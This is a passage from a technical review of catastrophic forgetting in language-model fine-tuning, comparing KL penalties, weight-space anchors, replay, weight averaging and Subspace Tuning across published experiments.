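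Other developers weaken the penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries with β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero afterwards. Without any penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving earlier. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty but relaxes it on tokens where the original model was unsure. In an arithmetic experiment, this did slightly better than the standard penalty, though the margins of error were wide.

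*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty and corrects the bias in K3 by reweighting each token according to how much its probability has changed since the model sampled it. Some specialised models also keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, uses β = 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, uses a penalty to preserve its language ability and output format.

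Evidence on whether the penalty prevents collapse is mixed. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without it and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), β = 0.001 did not stop the reward from crashing to zero around step 900 on a number puzzle. The researchers suggest that a KL penalty limits the average change but not a few very large updates. They tested no other strength in that setup. The two values of β are hard to compare because the tasks differ and the estimators may too.

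These decisions concern stability and reward on the new task, so they are weak evidence about forgetting. A developer can have good reasons to drop the KL penalty when training a model on mathematics without checking how this affects its refusals or translation.

Many recipes without a reference model still limit how far each update can move the model from the recent version that generated the training answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that removing a KL penalty to that recent version caused a comparison method to collapse when rewards were rare. Lambert explains that this kind of drift has become the more pressing problem for agents, whose long tasks may finish after the model has changed. Such a limit makes training steadier but isn't an anchor, because the comparison point moves with the model. A reference model updated as a slow moving average, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*,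 restrains the model somewhat more but still permits a large total change.

Some developers have moved the output comparison to a later stage. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained more than ten specialist models, then trained one student to match them using reverse KL on the student's own answers. They say this avoids the performance loss that often comes from merging weights. GLM-5's developers found that successive stages of reinforcement learning could erode earlier skills, so they added a similar final stage, with saved models from the earlier stages as teachers. They took the prompts from those teachers' training sets, so the final stage covers skills that the most recent stage's prompts would have missed.

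## Which distance predicts forgetting

A developer who fine-tunes a model can't retest everything it used to do. If a distance predicted forgetting, the developer could use it to detect forgetting during training, with little computation and no examples of the old tasks. To compare candidate distances, researchers fine-tune many copies of a model in different ways, measure how far each copy has moved from the original under each distance, and check which distance best tracks the loss of old abilities.

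In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues argued that KL divergence predicts forgetting well and weight distance does not. Much of the recent debate is a response to that paper.

### The evidence for KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues first compared SFT with RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Stronger models generated the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. In a fourth experiment, OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot, learned to pick up a can in simulation. They measured forgetting by testing whether it could still open and close drawers.

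For each method, they trained models under many settings and kept the best trade-offs between new and old tasks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with losses on the old ones, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Repeating the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters didn't improve the trade-off.

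The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out which measurement explained this gap, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Like most language tasks, this one has many correct solutions. The researchers first trained the network jointly on parity and on classifying pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), with 500 images for each task. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

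One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another randomly labelled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. The researchers trained about 500 models per method by varying the learning rate and other settings. For each measurement, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

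| Measurement | R² on the toy task |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

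The SFT and RL models fell on a single curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL. Weight changes gave no such curve, since some large ones caused no forgetting and some small ones caused a lot. The table doesn't include the plain L2 distance that L2-SP penalises. The fit with forward KL was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They report R² values for the other measurements only on the toy task.

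### Old prompts and new prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on inputs from the new task, which is surprising because they used pictures of digits to predict losses on pictures of clothing.

KL on the old task's inputs would be a much less surprising predictor, because forward KL equals the loss on the reference model's own answers, up to a constant. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that if the model had fully learned a task, the rise in loss equals the forward KL on that task. For test scores between 0 and 1, a theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits the change to the average of √(2 KL) over the test's prompts, using reverse KL. If that KL is 0.005 nats on every prompt, the score can change by at most 10 percentage points. If it is above 0.5 nats on every prompt, the limit exceeds 1, which is already the largest change possible. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual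 Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound, also for prompts from the old task.

None of these results covers KL on new prompts. That is the useful measure because a developer always has the new prompts, but only experiments support it as a predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger KL on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. Some later theory, such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), assumes the relationship.

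### Why did the Fisher-weighted distance do badly?

In the derivation behind EWC, KL is approximately ½ *d*ᵀ*Fd* for a small parameter change *d*. A Fisher-weighted distance should therefore predict forgetting almost as well as KL does, but its R² was only 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, so their weighted distance approximates KL on clothing pictures. This makes the result more puzzling, because KL on the old inputs should track forgetting more closely than KL on the new ones. The approximation is more likely at fault, since it holds only near the starting weights. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how far the weights can move before the quadratic approximation becomes unreliable, and found that real RL runs passed that point within about 120 steps.

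The network's confidence may also matter. After training on only 500 clothing pictures, it probably classifies many of them with near certainty, and the Fisher information underestimates the importance of the weights that produce such answers, as it did for the model that refuses 99.9% of the time.

Fisher information can still predict forgetting better than raw distance. In the *MixSD* experiments, which covered about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes, squared weight distance correlated with forgetting at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. The concentration of the update on high-Fisher weights, regardless of the update's size, correlated at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57.

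Other tests have mostly found that weight distance predicts forgetting poorly. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tracked the L1, L2 and largest single weight changes during SFT and on-policy distillation. None noticeably separated the runs that forgot badly from the rest. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares runs on a texture dataset with nearly equal accuracy. Choosing among them by weight change selects one that retained 23.0% of the original ability, when another retained 86.2%. Similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' internal representations ranked the runs better, although activation changes had predicted poorly in the toy task. In *RAFT* (2026), by contrast, a method that forgot less than SFT also moved the weights 12.6% less, but this is a single comparison on one model.

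### Tests on other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but their evidence for the KL explanation is weaker. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle where the model must write an equation that reaches a target number. They compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT, one trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and the other, "Self-SFT", on correct answers sampled from the initial model. For two small models, they measured forward KL on 100 examples of the new task. Each cell below gives the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the forward KL.

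| Initial model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

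The correlation between KL and forgetting across these results is 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an R² of only 0.27. GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with higher KL forgot more in only two of six rows.

KL values from different tasks aren't comparable, which is part of the problem. Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while Qwen trained with Self-SFT on MMLU had a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14 points. Within each task, the same figures give a correlation between KL and forgetting of 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation is based on six models and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and the other methods. KL may therefore help rank runs on one task, but these results don't support a universal threshold above which a model starts to forget.

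In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters new facts from documents. They measured how KL per token on those documents correlated with forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. For synthetic news articles, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55, and one was 0.39.

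Each correlation is computed from only six fine-tuned models, so it must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% significance test. None of the eight does. The biomedical training also caused less forgetting, which leaves less variation to predict. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the relationship, but it also isn't much evidence against it.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct conflict in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, using the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a similar science task. Their RL model retained more old abilities than their SFT model, even though its KL, measured on the older tasks, was larger. They ran RL on top of the SFT model instead of starting afresh, so this isn't an exact replication. Both findings could still hold, because KL also counts harmless changes, such as a correct answer in different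 words. The bound in *TMS* limits how much a score can fall at a given KL, but it doesn't require any fall.

Two smaller studies also found that the size of the output change can be a poor predictor of forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different output distance. Two of its models had almost identical values, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), forgetting rose with KL under evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights, but showed no association with KL under GRPO, which included a KL penalty.

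An accurate prediction of average forgetting can still miss serious damage to particular abilities. When Kumar and colleagues trained vision-and-language models with RL on single domains, scores on one counting benchmark fell by up to 67%, while gains elsewhere kept the average flat. A single KL value can't show which abilities are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that an ability's improvement during post-training was a better guide. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most, such as instruction following and mathematics. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth.

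### Why on-policy training forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's advantage by where its training answers come from. Suppose a model samples answers from its own distribution *p* and learns only from the correct ones, the set *S*. For any distribution *q* that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the closest perfectly correct distribution is *p*(·|*S*), which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up.

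Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the reference network gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 0 a probability of 0.1, the other even digits 0.2 in total and the odd digits 0.2 in total. Removing the odd digits raises the probability of 4 to 0.625 and that of 0 to 0.125, which gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats. An SFT dataset that labels every even digit 0 is just as correct, but learning it perfectly gives a reverse KL of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats.

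RL repeats this step many times, and under certain conditions the process provably converges to the correct solution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while the best predictor in the toy task was forward KL, which is infinite for a perfectly accurate model if the reference model ever gives a wrong answer.

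In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would move the network least and used them for SFT. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels generated by an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest that RL's advantage comes from the distribution the model learns, not from the RL algorithm itself.

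RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared four training methods on chemistry questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, and an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion using REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's advantage estimate, which learned less than GRPO but also forgot little.

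Self-SFT complicates the explanation. Its training answers are correct samples from the initial model, so they come from the distribution the argument identifies as closest. Yet it caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT on MMLU and Countdown. The trained models still ended far from the initial model, with a KL of 39.3 for Llama on MMLU against 4.1 for GRPO. This is probably because Self-SFT trains repeatedly on at most five fixed answers per prompt, which can push the model towards those wordings. When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of every epoch, SFT learned as much with little or no forgetting.

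On-policy training has a smaller advantage when the model has to learn something far from what it already does. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with bell-shaped distributions, RL began to cause forgetting as the new target moved further away. Kumar and colleagues changed the toy experiment so that the network had learned only the clothing task before the parity training. GRPO then cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. In the original version, the network had already practised parity, which probably made it easier for RL to find a nearby solution.

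Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy data is the main cause. They reran the case in which Chen and colleagues saw the most forgetting, SFT of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method, choosing settings for both gain and retention. The two performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The on-policy method also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

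*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* likewise found that, in distillation, the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the text did. At equal learning rates, off-policy training caused slightly less forgetting. This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor* because it compared the best results over a range of learning rates, although its lowest rate for SFT on language models, 10⁻⁵, may still have been too high. The learning-rate results don't contradict the link between forgetting and KL, since smaller steps probably also produce a smaller KL. Joshi and colleagues did not include KL among the warning signs they tested.

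Other work links forgetting to particular features of the supplied answers. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT data contains many tokens to which the model gives low probability while confidently predicting another token. Such tokens are rare in the model's own answers, and ignoring them during training removed nearly all the forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified model of classification to show that even correct answers can disrupt old predictions if training also copies their style. Forgetting also depends on the match between teacher and student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

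These accounts overlap. Answers that are already likely under the model require smaller changes to it, whether the model generated them or someone selected them. On-policy sampling is a reliable way to get such answers, but the evidence suggests there are others.

### Does lowering KL prevent forgetting?

A measurement can predict forgetting without being a good penalty. Raising the learning rate tends to increase KL, weight distance and forgetting together, so a correlation across many learning rates doesn't show that any one of them causes another. The correlation could also weaken once training penalises the measurement directly. A KL penalty, for example, constrains the outputs only on the prompts it covers.

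The oracle-label experiment is the best evidence that KL plays a causal role in forgetting, because it changed the training data but not the SFT procedure, and forgetting fell as predicted. But it also removed labels that contradicted the network's existing predictions, which *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* identifies as the main source of damage. Forgetting could therefore have fallen because of the smaller KL, the fewer contradictions, or both.

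Removing the explicit KL penalty from GRPO had little effect on forgetting in most of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same for image tasks. On-policy training already keeps KL low, so the penalty has little left to reduce. These results don't show how a penalty would affect forgetting in SFT, where KL is usually much larger.

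The same caution applies to weight distance. A penalty is useful if it makes a training run less damaging than the same run without it. L2-SP did this on photographs, even though weight distance is a poor guide to which of two differently trained models has forgotten more.

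## Which methods keep the most capability in direct comparisons

Researchers compare anchors by fine-tuning the same model on the same data with each one, then testing old and new abilities. Their results conflict. A KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting in two studies but had almost no effect in a third. Averaging weights preserved old skills well on some pairs of tasks and lost them completely on others. Some of these differences arise because the models learned different amounts of the new task.

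### Comparing methods at equal learning

A method can score high on retention by barely changing the model, but then the model also learns little. Sawada and Goyal (2026) give an example in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa, and measured both learning and forgetting by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

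VeRA, SVF and TinyLoRA, three heavily constrained relatives of LoRA, ended with a perplexity of 13.0 to 13.2 on encyclopedia text, against 19.6 for standard LoRA. They forgot little because they also learned little from the training mixture, where they only reached 9.7 to 11.5, against 4.77 for standard LoRA. LoRA with an added penalty that spreads each update over more directions beat standard LoRA on both measures, reaching 4.53 on the mixture and 14.65 on the encyclopedia text. This is much better evidence of an improvement than low forgetting alone.

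A fair comparison therefore trains with each method at several strengths and measures how much capability is retained at a given level of learning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) does this with four strengths of EWC and three amounts of replay, each over a range of learning rates, and draws one curve per method through the best results.

Comparisons also have to vary the learning rate, because it can control forgetting without any anchor. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a method that adjusts only the learning rate and leaves the training loss unchanged. If a researcher trains the unanchored baseline at a needlessly high rate, the anchor will appear to prevent forgetting that a lower rate would also have prevented.

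The same problem affects replay. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, and replay, which meant full fine-tuning on an equal mixture of medical text and general web pages. When a single model had written the medical training text, average scores on five unrelated tests were 66.9% for full fine-tuning, 62.8% for LoRA and 67.4% for replay. Replay therefore retained half a point more than full fine-tuning, but it scored 5.8 points lower on one test of the new medical knowledge (63.8% against 69.6%) and 0.7 points lower on the other (65.6% against 66.3%). LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on both learning and retention, although developers often expect it to trade some learning for less forgetting.

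### A weak KL penalty combined with web text

The best evidence for a KL penalty in ordinary supervised fine-tuning comes from Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on five tasks, including simplifying text and writing headlines, with only 1,000 training examples per task.

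They tested two remedies, a reverse KL penalty on the new task's own prompts and approximate replay, both separately and together. Approximate replay mixes in ordinary next-token training on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that stands in for the pretraining data.

The table averages their results over the four model sizes. Forgetting is the drop in points on six general benchmarks. Learning is the gain in BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. BERTScore was about 81 before training. The replay columns show runs that used one web example for each training example.

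| KL strength β | Forgetting, no replay | Learning, no replay | Forgetting, with replay | Learning, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

With learning held roughly constant, the weak penalty alone left 55% of the original forgetting, and replay alone left 35%. Together they left 2.8 points, close to the 2.9 or so expected if they worked independently. Using three web examples per training example reduced forgetting to 2.0 points, a more than sevenfold reduction, with a learning gain of 2.7 and no loss of learning. Using seven web examples brought no further improvement.

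Stronger penalties prevented nearly all forgetting but also reduced learning. Without replay, the models kept about 70% of the usual gain on the new task at β = 0.01 and less than 30% at β = 0.1. Comparing methods on forgetting alone would therefore favor the strongest penalty, even though it left the models close to where they started.

Replay takes more compute than the KL penalty. Replaying one web example per training example doubles the training text. With LoRA, the KL penalty adds only an extra pass through the reference model.

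The unprotected models forgot a surprising amount for such small datasets. Losses grew with model size, from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest, and the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the original 1.5-billion-parameter one. Riemer and colleagues did not test any weight penalty, and they used one learning rate throughout, chosen in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model. A lower rate might have reduced the losses and made both remedies look less beneficial.

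### KL against weight penalties on factual knowledge

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the two families directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught Qwen 2.5 models new facts using a training set of 8,000 questions that the model already answered reliably and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. They measured forgetting of old facts on a separate set of questions with well-known answers.

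Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the separate set first rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on the known facts alone did not cause this drop, so the new facts were responsible.

The output anchor was a forward KL penalty on the training questions. The reference model was a copy that had already trained on the known facts for one pass. This copy had learned the question format, so the penalty did not oppose learning it. Final accuracy on the old facts was 91%. At comparable levels of new learning, L2, EWC, LoRA and ordinary weight decay all ended between 78% and 84%, close to the 78% of unprotected fine-tuning.

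It may seem odd that a penalty on the training questions let the model learn new answers to them. The weighted-average formula for a KL penalty on training prompts suggests why. If the penalty has the same weight as the training loss, the ideal model gives the new answer a probability of at least one half. The rest follows the reference model's guesses, which for an unknown fact probably cover many different answers. The new answer is then still the most likely one, and accuracy only depends on that. (Kaplan and colleagues also adjusted the sharpness of the two distributions, so the formula is only a rough guide to their setup.)

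This test was favourable to KL because half the training questions were about the same kind of facts as the forgetting test. But EWC had a similar advantage, because Kaplan and colleagues estimated its Fisher information from the known facts.

Another of their experiments may help explain why weight penalties did poorly. They taught models invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random identifiers. After learning that a fictional place called Bergadena is in Greece, for instance, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of realistic names but stayed near zero for random identifiers, even with a million new facts. The damage depended on whether new facts overlapped with stored ones in the model's internal representations. L2-SP penalises the size of the weight change regardless of this overlap.

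The KL penalty also worked on ordinary instruction data. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset raised its score on a test of answer quality from 38.8% to 50.5% without the penalty and to 52.3% with it. Accuracy on old facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% without the penalty but rose to 85.2% with it. Training only the attention layers gave slightly higher accuracy on old facts (86.0%) but raised the answer-quality score only to 47.2%. In the experiment with new facts, attention-only training had preserved old knowledge by learning only about 1% of the new facts.

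### A KL penalty that did not prevent forgetting

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned all its weights on worked solutions to science and finance questions and added a reverse KL penalty on the tokens of those solutions. They measured older abilities by the average score on five benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, which was 78.0% for the original model.

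| KL strength β | Finance accuracy | Older abilities after finance | Science accuracy | Older abilities after science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4% | 23.6% | not run | not run |
| 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% | 79.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% | 64.3% |

On finance, the penalty gave no protection at any strength, and the strongest setting made both learning and forgetting worse. The science results are harder to interpret because the experiment has no run without a penalty. The penalised runs lost between 13.7 and 17.9 points, compared with 25.5 for unprotected fine-tuning on science in the paper's main experiment, so the penalty may have helped somewhat. But the original model averaged 81.0% in the main experiment, so the evaluations evidently differed and the losses are not strictly comparable.

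Chavan and colleagues also tried using KL to repair a model after fine-tuning. On science, this reduced the loss of older abilities from 25.5 points to 10.7, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.6% to 68.4%. On finance, it recovered none of the lost abilities.

### Barring updates along the main directions of each weight matrix

Chavan and colleagues propose a weight-space alternative, Subspace Tuning, which restricts the direction of each update and leaves its size free. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

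$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part measures how much of the layer's input lies along the direction *v_i*, multiplies that amount by σ*_i*, and writes the result along the output direction *u_i*. The parts with the largest σ*_i* have the strongest effect on typical inputs. Put the top *k* output directions into a matrix *U_k* and the top *k* input directions into *V_k*. Subspace Tuning replaces every proposed update Δ*W* with

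$$\Pi(\Delta W)=(I-U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-V_kV_k^{\top}).$$

The right factor removes any response to the protected input directions, and the left factor removes any change to the protected output directions. For example, in a two-by-two matrix whose main directions lie along the first axis, only the bottom-right entry could change.

The method protects 99% of the directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so an update has 1,681 independent numbers instead of 16.8 million. An optional refresh recomputes the directions every few steps, which gives the model more room to learn but weakens the protection of the original matrix.

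The projection has to come after the optimiser, because Adam's rescaling can reintroduce changes in the protected directions. In a small test where the researchers projected only the gradient, 69% of the resulting weight change still lay in those directions.

The main results for Qwen3-8B are below. "Refresh" means recomputing the protected directions every ten steps. The last three columns give the change in older abilities, in percentage points.

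| Training data | New task, original model | New task, SFT | New task, Subspace Tuning | New task, with refresh | Older abilities, SFT | Older abilities, Subspace Tuning | Older abilities, with refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 84.0% | −25.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Finance | 70.5% | 72.3% | 73.0% | 75.3% | −57.3 | +1.3 | −5.3 |
| Pathology | 78.3% | 80.4% | 77.3% | 82.1% | −46.3 | −3.8 | −8.7 |
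| Medicine | 74.8% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 76.6% | −44.7 | −2.1 | −9.8 |

In science, Subspace Tuning learned more than SFT and forgot almost nothing, although another table in the same paper puts the loss without refresh at 2.1 points instead of 1.0. In pathology and medicine, the version without refresh preserved old abilities but scored below the original model on the new task. The version with refresh is the fairer comparison, and it learned more and forgot less than SFT in all four subjects.

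The size of the advantage is less certain. All methods used the same learning rate, and Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that Subspace Tuning and SFT may need different ones. When they varied the rate on finance, SFT reached the highest individual scores on the new task at the lowest rate they tried. The advantage also shrank on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model that does not write out long reasoning. After training on tool use, SFT lost 11.3 points and Subspace Tuning lost 5.6. On science questions, SFT lost 5.5 and Subspace Tuning lost 5.7.

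Subspace Tuning restricts changes to the weights, but it also kept the outputs closer to the original model's. Forward KL on general encyclopedia text was two to four times lower than with unrestricted training. A developer can therefore keep the output distance small without adding a penalty for it.

The researchers also found damage that accuracy scores would not show. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, another reasoning model, on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. SFT made its reasoning much shorter. Self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own rewritten versions of the supplied answers, kept the reasoning long, but the model began to cite a "reference solution" that nobody had given it. It probably learned to do this because it could see the supplied answer while writing its training text. Adding Subspace Tuning substantially reduced these fabrications.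 The researchers counted them by searching for set phrases, so the true rate may be higher.

### Averaging during training

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) compared weight averaging with a wide range of other methods for reducing the loss of older language abilities during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Interpolating between the weights before and after RLHF gave the best balance between reward and retention, and using different mixing ratios for different layers improved it further. *PEFT-Arena* later found that interpolation could also recover general ability after supervised fine-tuning.

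A single average at the end can fail when the new task has erased the old one. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, average repeatedly during training instead. After each fixed fraction of the run, they replace the current weights with the midpoint between them and the reference weights, then continue training. In their tests on language models, the reference was a model already fine-tuned on mathematics, and the new task was law. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters:

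| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Law (CaseHOLD) |
|---|---|---|
| Before law training | 60% | 26% |
| No protection | 0% | 78% |
| One average at the end | 1% | 81% |
| Average every half of training | 12% | 77% |
| Average every quarter of training | 35% | 79% |
| Replay, 5% mathematics data | 41% | 78% |
| Replay, 10% mathematics data | 51% | 79% |

All the protected models learned about the same amount of law, so their mathematics scores are comparable. Averaging after every quarter of training retained far more mathematical ability than averaging once, and replay retained even more. On Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kleiman and colleagues also varied the mixing weight of the single average. A single average with three quarters of the weight on the mathematics model scored 27% on mathematics and 42% on CaseHOLD. Averaging after every tenth of training scored 36% and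 59%, so a poorly chosen mixing weight does not fully explain the advantage of repeated averaging.

Other task pairs were less favourable. When Llama 2 learned law after mathematics, averaging every quarter preserved all its mathematical ability, but the model scored 13% on a test about terms of service, compared with 86% without protection. When Pythia learned programming after mathematics, averaging twice gave the same result as averaging once: about 33% on mathematics and 6% on programming.

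Repeated averaging is closely related to L2-SP. Suppose a program averages after every step and gives the reference a small weight *b*:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-b)\big(\theta-a\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}\big)+b\,\theta_0 .$$

With *b* = ηα and *a* = η/(1 − ηα), this is exactly an L2-SP step with learning rate η and penalty strength α. Averaging every quarter of training applies the same pull in a few large jumps, which saves computation. Kleiman and colleagues found that it outperformed L2, which in turn outperformed EWC. But they tested this only on a small network that learned even digits and then odd ones, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

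Their measurements of weight distance help explain what averaging does. For Pythia, the distance from the mathematics model was 91 with no protection, 46 with one average, 24 with an average every quarter and 11 with one every tenth. Mathematics scores rose steadily as the distance fell, so weight distance was a good guide to retention within one method. Replay with 10% mathematics data ended at a distance of 82 but scored 33%, slightly more than the model at 24, because the old examples influenced where the weights went.

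### When the training recipe matters more than the anchor

Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared four anchors directly in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*. They trained a small Qwen model, mostly on synthetic examples, to find the right instructions for an AI agent in a library of 34,396 "skills". The anchors were an L2 penalty towards the initial LoRA weights, EWC, a forward KL penalty on the model's ranking of candidate skills, and a penalty on changes to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each skill).

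The table shows recall, the share of the correct skills that appear among the model's top ten. The first and last columns use real tasks.

| Training | SkillsBench (21 tasks) | Synthetic (2,414 tasks) | Terminal-Bench (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.9% | 53.4% | 85.0% |
| Aggressive LoRA, no anchor | 50.7% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Gentle LoRA with L2 | 54.0% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| Gentle LoRA with EWC | 54.0% | 60.7% | 85.0% |
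| Gentle LoRA with KL | 54.0% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| Gentle LoRA with embedding penalty | 54.0% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
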